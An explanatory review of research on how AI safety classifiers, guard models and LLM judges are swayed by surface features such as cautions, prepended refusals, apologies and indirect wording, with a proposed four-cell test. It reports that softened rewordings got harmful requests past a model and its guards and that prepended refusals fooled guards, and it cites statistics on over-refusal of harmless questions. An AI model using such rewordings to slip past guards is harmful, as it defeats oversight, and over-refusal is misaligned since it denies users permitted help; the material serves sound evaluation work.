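Chatbots often attach a caution to a harmful answer, but this does not show that the caution would mislead a classifier. Researchers test this with matched pairs. Most of the pairs vary apologies, refusals or indirect phrasing, which are related to the inverted warning but are not examples of it.

### How a classifier comes to trust a caution

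Suppose a developer trains a classifier on labelled texts, and cautions appear in 80% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. Cautions are then 16 times as common in the safe texts.

Now take a text whose content alone makes it 9 to 1 likely to be unsafe, a probability of 90%. If the classifier treats the content and the caution as independent clues, adding a caution multiplies the odds by 5/80:

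9/1 × 5/80 = 9/16

Odds of 9 to 16 are a probability of 9/25, or 36%. A classifier that flags anything above 50% would flag the original text but pass the version with a caution. It would flag a text with a caution only if the odds that the text is unsafe, judged by its content alone, were above 16 to 1, or about 94%.

A missing caution also counts as evidence that a text is unsafe. In this example, 95% of unsafe texts and 20% of safe ones have no caution, so a missing caution multiplies the odds that a text is unsafe by 4.75. If a text's content alone made it 20% likely to be unsafe, the missing caution would raise that to 54%, and the classifier would flag it.

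The 36% is a sound estimate as long as new texts resemble the training texts and the two clues are independent. The estimate becomes too low when harmful texts start to carry cautions as often as safe ones. A caution should then leave the odds at 9 to 1, but the classifier still divides them by 16. The table, which assumes 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, shows the same failure for a cruder classifier that ignores content and passes every text with a caution.

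| | 5% of unsafe texts have cautions | 80% of unsafe texts have cautions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts passed | 25 | 400 |
| Safe texts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 87.5% | 50% |

When cautions are equally common in both groups, the crude classifier does no better than chance. Cautions can be this common in harmful texts. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2023 test, 94% of the chatbots' harmful answers included one.

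A large model can learn a subtler pattern, such as that a caution means little when detailed instructions follow it. But it needs training texts that show this, and some real training sets have almost none. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two sets used to train guard models, focusing on refusals, rather than cautions, in replies to harmful requests. In WildGuardMix, used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals were labelled harmless. In GR-Train, used to train GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful.

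These counts are even more lopsided than those in the example. In WildGuardMix, refusals make up 82% of the harmless replies and none of the harmful ones. In GR-Train, they make up 87% of the harmless replies and 0.6% of the harmful ones. With GR-Train's figures, the calculation above would lower the probability that a text is harmful from 90% to about 5%.

The imbalance comes from how developers collect such data. They often get harmless replies from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful replies from models without safety training. Each source has its own style, so a reply's style predicts its label.

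### Stock phrases in refusal training

Refusal training can create similar shortcuts. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on safety data. In the first 40 steps, its refusals became tied to the standard formatting around the prompt. Over the next 60, sensitive words seemed to become the main trigger. By then the model was earning almost the maximum reward, so it could gain little more by learning a better basis for refusal.

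Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested one possible cause directly. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. The requests stayed the same, but some versions of the replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while others gave only the reasons.

The researchers then tried harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" They counted partial refusals and overcautious answers to the harmless requests as failures to comply.

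| Model and training replies | Harmless lookalikes answered (two test sets) | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: refusal and reasons | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: reasons only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Mistral-7B: refusal and reasons | 49%, 55% | 1%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B: reasons only | 75%, 77% | 4%, 6% |

Removing a stock phrase from 256 training replies therefore greatly changed how the models treated harmless requests. Kim and Kim conclude that the phrase makes models rely on superficial cues. Part of the change could instead come from models becoming more willing to answer anything, since those trained on reasons alone also answered slightly more harmful requests. But that increase was at most six percentage points, compared with 19 to 32 points for the harmless lookalikes, so these models became better at telling the two apart.

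The content of the reasons mattered too. Llama answered 80% and 72% of the lookalikes when the reasons named the specific harmful act, but only 66% and 60% when they referred to "this kind of behavior" or similar. A general caution may teach a model poorly because it fits almost any request.

### A refusal or a caution in front of a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues also tested whether guards had learned the pattern in the training data. They added a refusal to the start of 282 harmful replies from a standard test set, leaving the rest unchanged. They tested three refusals on nine guards. As controls, they used other sentences, including a general remark that the topic raised safety concerns and an irrelevant fact about geography.

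In these studies, the control with the safety remark comes closest to testing cautions. The table shows the share of the 282 replies that each guard correctly called harmful at first but stopped calling harmful once the researchers added the sentence. The refusal column averages the results for the three refusals.

| Guard | Refusal | Caution | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 26.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
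| Llama Guard 3 1B | 16.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 13.5% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 9.9% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 4.3% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Refusals misled some guards badly. The most effective one made WildGuard miss another 38% of the replies. WildGuard had caught only 67% before, so it lost more than half of its catches. The two Nemotron guards' verdicts changed much less. Their training data included 5,200 extra safe replies that explained harms, offered other help or changed the subject, so not all the safe replies were refusals. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the extra replies helped.

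The caution had little effect. For most guards, it changed about as many verdicts as the irrelevant fact did, which suggests that adding any sentence changes a few borderline verdicts. The two Qwen3Guard models may be exceptions. The larger one changed 11 verdicts after the caution and two after the irrelevant fact, but with nine guards in the table, one or two such gaps could occur by chance.

This result is encouraging, but it applies to only one kind of caution, a single general sentence that named no hazard, no consequence and nothing to avoid. A full warning would also add words about danger, so it might have more effect or less.

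None of the guards responded as strongly as the simple calculation predicts for GR-Train, so the content evidently affected their verdicts too. They also responded to more than isolated words. A fragment of one refusal changed 5% of WildGuard's verdicts, and the complete sentence changed 21%.

WildGuard gives a separate verdict on whether a reply refuses the request. In 38% of the cases where its verdict on harm changed, its verdict on refusal did not, so mistaking harmful replies for refusals does not seem to explain all the changes.

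### Apologies and LLM judges

LLM judges often compare two answers instead of labelling one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) tested how superficial features affect these comparisons. They used 11 judges from five model families and 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Various models' answers to these prompts formed 2,303 pairs, and three trained people compared each pair.

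The researchers made five kinds of changes. They added to answers an apology with a refusal to respond, a fake source, or a closing offer of further help. They also lengthened answers without changing their meaning, and swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

In the tie test, a judge compared an answer with an altered copy. The right verdict was a tie, because the alteration did not change the substance. The score, called net preference, is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. A score of 100 means the judge always chose the altered copy, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

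The win-rate test was closer to how developers use judges. The researchers took pairs of answers from two different models, altered all the answers from one model, and measured how much its share of wins changed. The table gives both results for the apology.

| Judge | Tie test: net preference for the apology | Win-rate test: change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 |
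| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76% | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | +4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40% | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 39% | +1 |
| Command R Plus | -2% | +1 |
| Command R | -49% | -8 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer. Command R Plus showed practically no preference, and the smaller Command R favored the copy without the apology. The researchers work at Cohere, which makes both Command R models. This is a reason to check Command R Plus's good result independently, although they also reported Command R's poor one.

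Even a slight preference for apologies could produce the 97%, because the apology is the only difference between the answers in the tie test. In the win-rate test, where the answers differ in substance, the apology had a much smaller effect. But if two models were equally safe and one apologised before every answer, GPT-4 Turbo would still give that model about 65% of the wins.

In both tests, the judges chose the safer of two answers and never had to say whether either was acceptable, so the tests don't measure missed harm. A judge could prefer the apologetic copy and still consider both harmful. Arguably, an answer that first declines is slightly better than one that doesn't, though it is hard to see why that would justify a 15-point difference.

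Swapping the order of the answers moved win rates by up to 29 points, more than the apology did. Most judges that reacted to the fake source rated the answer lower. Longer wording changed win rates by no more than about two points, contrary to the common belief that judges favour long answers.

Agreement with people did not predict which judges would be less affected by these features. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and larger models agreed more often than smaller ones from the same family. But the larger models were not consistently less affected. For example, Llama 3 70B preferred the apology more strongly than Llama 3 8B in the tie test, and less strongly in the win-rate test.

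In the worked example, a classifier that looked only for cautions still agreed with the labels 87.5% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe the same problem with apologies. If 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge's high agreement with people cannot show whether it recognises safety or just apologies.

The researchers also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel combined Command R Plus with two judges with opposite biases toward answer order. It was more robust than most single judges and agreed well with people, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Most of these judges erred in the same direction on apologies, and a panel can cancel out errors only when they are opposite.

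An earlier study, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), did measure missed harm. It used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in three ordinary styles. People who labelled the rewrites agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. In the least favourable style, one judge's rate of missed harm rose from 12% to 36%, two others' rose by 20 and 10 percentage points, and the fourth did slightly better. The largest increase amounts to only 12 of the 50 harmful replies. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, so restyling does not always make harmful text look safer.

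These judges are all old by late-2026 standards. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 audit of eight judges, found that a cautious tone alone changed few verdicts, that some judges had specific weaknesses, and that one guard model remained stable throughout.

### The same request in blunt and indirect words

Harmful text can also lose the features that make it look harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested this on the language model Gemma 4 31B and the guards that might protect it, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each request had three versions (indirect, direct and blunt) that asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim.

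The researcher sent each version to Gemma eight times and counted the request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded directly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. It answered 60 in their original wording, so an ordinary test would have found a rate of 9%, but indirect wording raised it to 53%.

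Two people examined 100 sets of three versions to check whether the indirect versions asked for something milder. One judged that all 100 sets preserved the request, and the other judged that 97 did. Two automatic graders also compared Gemma's answers with the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in softer words, and for 297 of these both graders rated at least one answer harmful. People who reviewed 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

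The difference between the direct and blunt versions is less certain. The two people usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but one put all three in the intended order only 38% of the time and the other only 33%, compared with 17% by chance. The indirect versions were also the longest, so length or framing may explain part of the effect.

All four guards flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. To make the guards comparable, the researcher set each one's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from real users. The last column of the table shows, for each guard, how many of the 344 requests had a version that the guard missed and Gemma answered.

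| Guard | Flagged when blunt | Flagged when direct | Flagged when indirect | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 153 |

The model and its guards thus tend to fail on the same requests. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that Gemma refused and 4% of those that Gemma answered. A guard adds protection only when the model would otherwise answer. A developer who tests a guard on blunt requests could conclude that it catches almost everything, although Gemma would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway.

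When the researcher sorted the requests into eight categories of harm and pooled the guards' results, the guards caught more of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered in every category. Gemma may still have answered the milder requests within each category, which the guards could reasonably flag less often. The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 27 blunt requests and 482 indirect ones.

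Making the guards stricter reduced the misses but didn't remove the gap. Even when the guards were allowed to flag 10% of harmless requests, they passed more than a third of the 344. Combining two guards rarely helped at the same rate of false flags, because they tended to miss the same requests. Later in the study, retraining guards on all three wordings of each request narrowed the gap.

### Evidence from inside the models

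The flag rates show that wording changes verdicts, but not why. A guard might respond to bluntness itself, or softer wording might make the harm harder to recognise. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text.

The researcher first built a measure of how harmful a request appears in Gemma's activations. They averaged the activations for 100 harmful prompts and for 100 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "harm direction". A request scores higher the further its activations lie in that direction. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the scores for ordinary harmless requests.

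Gemma's scores fell as the wording softened. They dropped by an average of 3.8 standard deviations for the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer. A similar measure inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 for the same requests. Both models therefore represented the indirect requests internally as less harmful, although they asked for the same thing as the blunt ones.

The researcher next tried steering the guard model, Qwen3Guard. Using half of the requests, the researcher calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one, then added this change to its activations while it processed indirect requests from the other half. The text stayed the same, but the guard's activations became more like those for a blunt request. The table shows how often the guard flagged requests that Gemma had answered.

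| Size of the push | Towards bluntness | Harm direction removed | Bluntness learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth of the average shift | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random pushes had almost no effect, so disturbing the guard is not enough to make it flag more. The most informative test used 450 harmless requests, each written in an indirect and a blunt version, so the shift between versions had nothing to do with harmful aims. Adding that shift still raised the flag rate from 26% to 96%. The guard evidently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

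The column with the harm direction removed is harder to interpret. Bluntness may affect the verdict independently of harm, but models can store information about harm in several directions, and removing one leaves the others. The experiment also covers only one guard and only pushed requests towards bluntness. It shows that looking blunt can make Qwen3Guard flag a request, which is consistent with softness causing its misses but does not prove it.

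It is reasonable to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. People who openly state a harmful aim probably mean harm more often than people who ask indirectly, just as cautions in the worked example were more common in safe texts. But indirect wording then counts against the evidence from the content, even though these requests were harmful in every version.

Feng and colleagues disabled parts of the guards that seemed to produce their response to refusals. After they disabled 8.6% of the components they considered in WildGuard, the share of harmful replies it passed because of at least one of the three refusals fell from 38% to 3%. It still recognised harm and genuine refusals about as well as before, so its tendency to pass replies because of refusals was partly separate from its ability to recognise refusals.

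Latent Guard is a monitor that compares a model's activations for a request with its activations for harmful and harmless examples. It relies on the idea that activations may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than the model's behaviour suggests. In the study of blunt and indirect requests, it caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those Gemma answered.

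Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the idea on 15 models with reworded harmful and harmless requests. Their baseline was a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs without analyzing sentence structure. In every model, this classifier ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard did. More flexible monitors did about as well as ordinary text classifiers trained on the same examples.

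Monitors that read activations just before the model replied did better, catching 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same rate of false flags. But their readings closely followed the model's decision whether to refuse, and part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' keyword check had missed. A monitor that mostly repeats the model's decision is of little use when that decision is wrong. So far there is little evidence of an internal judgement of harm that wording doesn't affect.

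### What a direct test would need

An apology or refusal suggests that the speaker won't help, while a caution is a claim that something is dangerous. Feng and colleagues' caution had a weak effect, which suggests that guards may treat the two quite differently.

Indirect wording is less similar to an inverted warning, because it removes the language that makes a request look dangerous, whereas an inverted warning usually adds such language. If a guard is less likely to flag text that contains cautions but more likely to flag text that mentions danger, an inverted warning would have two opposing effects, and the existing results cannot show which would be stronger.

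A direct test would use complete, realistic texts, such as false security alerts, advertisements posing as warnings, and bad advice with a caution attached. Each harmful text would be paired with a harmless counterpart, and both would be tested with and without the warning features. Comparing the classifier's verdicts on the four versions would show how much it responds to form and how much to function. The classifier's policy would also have to cover fraud and deceptive promotion.

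The test should include an irrelevant addition of about the same length, as Feng and colleagues' did, to separate the effect of a caution from the effect of any extra text. It should also score each text several times. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of replies when given the same text again, a larger share than any of their additions changed. They also had people check a sample of the labels in their test set and found about 8% wrong. Errors on that scale could easily hide a small effect.

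A test needs many texts to measure a small effect precisely. If a caution changed six verdicts out of 282, or about 2%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 4.6%. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 harmful texts for each kind of inverted warning.

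## Honest warnings flagged as harmful, and tests that separate form from function

A classifier can also make the opposite error and flag honest warnings. An honest warning names a danger and sometimes has to repeat the claim it argues against. The closest evidence on this error comes from counterspeech, which is speech that answers hate or misinformation. Someone who writes that a vaccine rumour is false is warning other readers about it, and usually repeats part of it.

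### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who calls a vaccine dangerous uses that claim, while a person who criticises someone else for saying so only mentions it.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell the difference. They used 1,826 pairs of texts, each containing a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words shared by the two texts averaged 3.4 words.

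One task was to distinguish texts that used the harmful language from texts that only mentioned it. The other was a classifier's ordinary job of identifying hate speech or misinformation. If a model flagged in the second task a reply that opposed the harmful language, a platform that acted on the result would censor that reply.

| Model | Replies to hate: mistaken for use | Replies to hate: flagged as hate | Replies to misinformation: mistaken for use | Replies to misinformation: flagged as misinformation |
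|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18% | 26% | 34% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7% | 11% | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 9% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears best at recognising mentions partly because it labelled too many texts as mentions. It missed half of the texts that actually used misinformation, while GPT-4 missed 4%. Older specialised classifiers did worse on some replies. One fake-news detector flagged 98% of the replies that corrected misinformation.

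GPT-4 censored replies more often when it had confused mention with use. It flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use in the first task, and 5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Some replies may simply be hard to read, which would cause both errors.

GPT-4 flagged 25% of replies to misinformation when the replies contained quotation marks and 10% when they didn't, although few contained any. It made more errors on replies that discussed mRNA or gene therapy than on replies with words such as "fake" and "lying", so it was apparently more likely to misjudge a calm, factual correction than an angry one.

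Gligorić and colleagues then added the distinction to GPT-4's instructions. They defined use and mention, said that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of replies it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The model also caught slightly less real harm, as detection fell from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation.

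Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of text is. For misinformation, the new instructions prevented about six in every hundred replies from being wrongly flagged, but caused between two and three more false statements in every hundred to be missed. They would reduce total errors only where there are at least 40 replies for every 100 false statements. A platform might still accept more errors in total if it considers censoring a correction worse than missing a rumour.

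Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content could spread by taking the form of counterspeech. A model that recognises mentions by their quotation marks and disapproving verbs still relies on form, so an inverted warning with the same features could get past it.

### Tests made of small, named functions

A single accuracy score does not show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from software engineering, in which testers check each function of a program separately. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 of 59 candidate functions, 18 for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case differs only minimally from a hateful one, as when "I love immigrants" replaces "I hate immigrants". After five people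 had checked every case, 3,728 remained.

Two of the functions concern counterspeech that quotes or refers to hate. Perspective, a comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, got 16% and 18% of these cases right. SiftNinja, a rival product, got 80% and 79% right, but only because it flagged very little, including just 9% of the hateful cases. A test that contained only counterspeech would have made SiftNinja look like the better classifier.

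*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions of ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully or partly refused 56% of the questions that only asked for a definition, such as what armed robbery is. One model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

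Strong recent models do well on both tests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) report that four language models scored between 95% and 97% on HateCheck in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found the older tests of needless refusal close to saturated: models make too few errors on them to distinguish one model from another. Jordan also counted the models' own refusals separately from blocks by the providers' classifiers, though a user may not know which of the two stopped an honest question from being answered.

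These scores may overstate the progress, because both tests have been public for years and could be in the models' training data. Progress is also uneven. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), three smaller open models, Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, misclassified 77% to 94% of the HateCheck cases in which counterspeech quotes hate.

A model can also score well overall and still make a consistent error. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates that name each of seven groups in turn. Hy4 Preview, one of the models Wang and Song tested, had 96% balanced accuracy but missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Only a comparison of otherwise identical sentences could have revealed this gap. In 22 of the 30 templates they examined, the model explained the sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed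 at one individual, but cited protected status for at least one other group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) scores models on such comparisons, using texts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In 72 of its pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. A model earns credit only if it labels both correctly. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. A frontier language model got everything right, which Yadav and Bhardwaj present as a ceiling.

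They also found that such a test can accidentally reveal its own labels. An existing Hinglish collection had replaced offensive words with placeholder codes, and the codes appeared only in comments labelled misogynistic. A rule that flagged every comment with a code scored 100% without using the rest of the text.

### False flags outside the standard tests

Audits from 2026 found many false flags on text that wasn't written for testing. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models and four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. One such sentence calls a drag queen one of a story's most compelling characters.

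These percentages are not false-flag rates for the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and both annotators were linguistics students. More generally, two of the guards, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, often flagged the same sentences as a simple list of sexual words. Their agreement with the list was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that large guards can share some of the faults of a word list.

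Several other studies point the same way:

- *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Four models flagged 21% to 28% when their instructions included "prototypical" examples, and 33% to 55% with "contextual" ones. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%.
- *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that models refused 20% of biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. Across all its prompts, including riskier ones, refusal rates ran from 0.6% for some models to 94.9% for another.
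- The developers of *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model, found that it sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. They also thought that some of its apparent false flags were errors in the test's labels.

Moderation can wrongly flag posts by the people its rules are meant to protect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites reports from members of marginalised groups that platforms removed their posts about hate speech and left the hate speech up. A platform that does this makes both a false positive and a false negative error, and readers see the harmful text without the warning against it.

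### Why the two errors pull against each other

If a developer responded to inverted warnings by making the classifier distrust all warnings, the classifier would also flag more honest ones, because they have the same alarm words and official tone.

Tests of current systems show this tension. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful texts, respectively. ShieldGemma's figure is partly due to its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

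*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) measured this trade-off in one classifier, ShieldGemma, using 300 posts with slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so Chance and Chang added a line stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The classifier's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for hostile ones, which brought some hostile posts closer to being allowed.

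WildGuard, which doesn't accept such a policy, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one. It is designed for chatbot conversations rather than social media posts, so this is a harsh test. The result still shows that a guard can flag almost all the harmful posts in a sample without distinguishing them from harmless ones.

If a classifier cannot distinguish honest warnings from promotion or harm disguised as warnings, changing its threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A classifier that better identifies what a text does can reduce both, and a test should be able to detect that improvement.

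### A four-cell test

A test that covers every combination of form and function needs four texts on each topic. This invented example is about a cactus, which daily watering will kill.

| | Harmful function | Harmless function |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | "Water your cactus every day." | "Water your cactus every three weeks." |
| Warning form | "CAUTION: The wrong amount of water can kill a cactus. Water yours every day." | "CAUTION: The wrong amount of water can kill a cactus. Water yours every three weeks." |

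The examples in each column differ only in form, and those in each row differ only in function. The opening caution is true in both warnings, so a classifier needs to know something about cacti to tell them apart.

Suppose a developer writes 100 such sets and runs a classifier on all 400 texts, with these results:

| | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
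| Plain form | 92 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 94% |
| Warning form | 55 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 62.5% |

A developer who tested only plain texts would report an accuracy of 94%, but the accuracy over all four cells is 78% (313 correct verdicts out of 400). Phrasing harmful advice as a warning lowers the number of flags from 92 to 55, while phrasing harmless advice as a warning raises it from 4 to 30.

The two gaps run in opposite directions, so an average would hide them. Overall, the classifier flags 48% of the plain texts and 42.5% of the warnings, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless advice much less well in the warnings. The flag rates for harmful and harmless advice differ by 88 points among plain texts and by only 25 among warnings.

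Treating all warnings the same way would not help. If the classifier flagged every warning, it would catch all 100 inverted ones but also wrongly flag all 100 honest ones, and its overall accuracy would fall to 72%. Passing every warning would also give 72%.

With 100 texts in each cell, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26 to 48 points for the larger gap and 16 to 36 for the smaller one, assuming the texts are independent. At this sample size, small differences between two classifiers could easily be due to chance.

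Scoring by pairs shows how often the classifier got both texts on a topic right, which the totals don't. It classified 55 inverted warnings and 70 honest ones correctly, but it could have got both right on anywhere from 25 to 55 topics. If the number is 25, it mostly gave both texts in a pair the same label. Yadav and Bhardwaj's rule, which counts a pair only if both texts are classified correctly, would give the actual number.

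Equal-sized cells are useful for finding faults, but they do not resemble real traffic, in which honest warnings probably far outnumber inverted ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 warnings are inverted. This classifier would flag 11 of those and 294 of the honest ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags on warnings would be right. A developer therefore needs a realistic sample as well as the four-cell results, to measure how often the classifier's flags would be wrong in practice.

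### Labelling what a text does

The test depends on people labelling function, and there is some evidence that this is easier than labelling intent. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked five annotators to judge whether each of 200 texts looked offensive, whether its author had a harmful aim, and whether it contained methods or details that a reader could copy. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of verdicts about appearance, 71% about intent and 83% about copyable methods or details.

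For harmful advice, "function" means roughly whether the text gives usable help. But annotators also agree more often when one answer is rare, and usable instructions are rarer than rude words in most collections of this kind. The 83% agreement may therefore make the question seem clearer than it is.

Annotators could label a text's function by asking what it leads readers to do, and who gains or loses if they do it. The table applies these questions to four texts.

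| Text | What a reader who follows it does | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine bank alert | Checks the account | The customer and the bank | Only the thief, if there is one |
| False-alarm scam | Sends savings to a stranger | The scammer | The reader |
| Advertisement that warns of house fires and sells smoke alarms | Buys a smoke alarm | The buyer and the seller | Nobody |
| Marmalade advertisement posing as a caution | Buys marmalade | The seller, and a buyer who likes marmalade | Nobody |

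A smoke alarm company can profit from an honest warning about a real danger, so the seller's profit cannot determine the label. Annotators should record promotion and harm separately, as they could with the brand names and promises that coders found in "drink responsibly" messages. A developer whose policy permits advertising could then ignore the promotion label and still use the harm label.

Harmful advice may help the reader who follows it and injure someone else. Annotators therefore need to consider people other than the reader, including anyone who would lose an honest warning if a platform removed it. Stranisci and colleagues let their annotators describe the harm that might follow from keeping a text and from removing it. The two annotators agreed on 85% of texts, but much of that agreement could arise by chance, and agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.46.

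Some labels will depend on outside facts, such as how much water a cactus needs. If annotators don't know these facts, choosing "uncertain", an option Zhang and colleagues provided, is better than guessing. A second annotator with the relevant knowledge could then decide.

### When the two texts are identical

A classifier whose only input is the text must label a genuine bank alert and a scammer's exact copy the same way, however well people labelled its training texts.

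Suppose a bank sends a message to 970 people and a scammer sends an identical one to 30 others. A classifier given only the text must either pass every copy and miss the 30 frauds, or flag every copy and block the 970 genuine alerts. More training data or a larger model would not change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the real messages from the fake ones.

Reclaimed slurs present the same difficulty. Chance and Chang point out that the same words can have opposite meanings depending on who writes them and in which community. HateCheck leaves out cases that need context beyond a single text. This keeps its labels clear, but a perfect score doesn't show whether a classifier can handle those cases.

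The sender, the link or phone number, and the destination of any money or login details distinguish a real bank alert from a fake one. A sender's name is easy to imitate, but the destination is harder to disguise because the fraud works only if the money or details reach the criminal. The advice to ignore the message and contact the bank through a known number works for the same reason, since the customer then reaches the bank instead of the criminal, whatever the message says.

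A benchmark for scam detection should therefore include genuine alerts as well as frauds, and some of the frauds should use exactly the same words as a genuine alert. Only the sender or the link would differ. HateCheck and XSTest can't serve as models for these pairs because all their cases consist of text alone. The benchmark should score systems that receive only the text separately from those that can check where the link leads.

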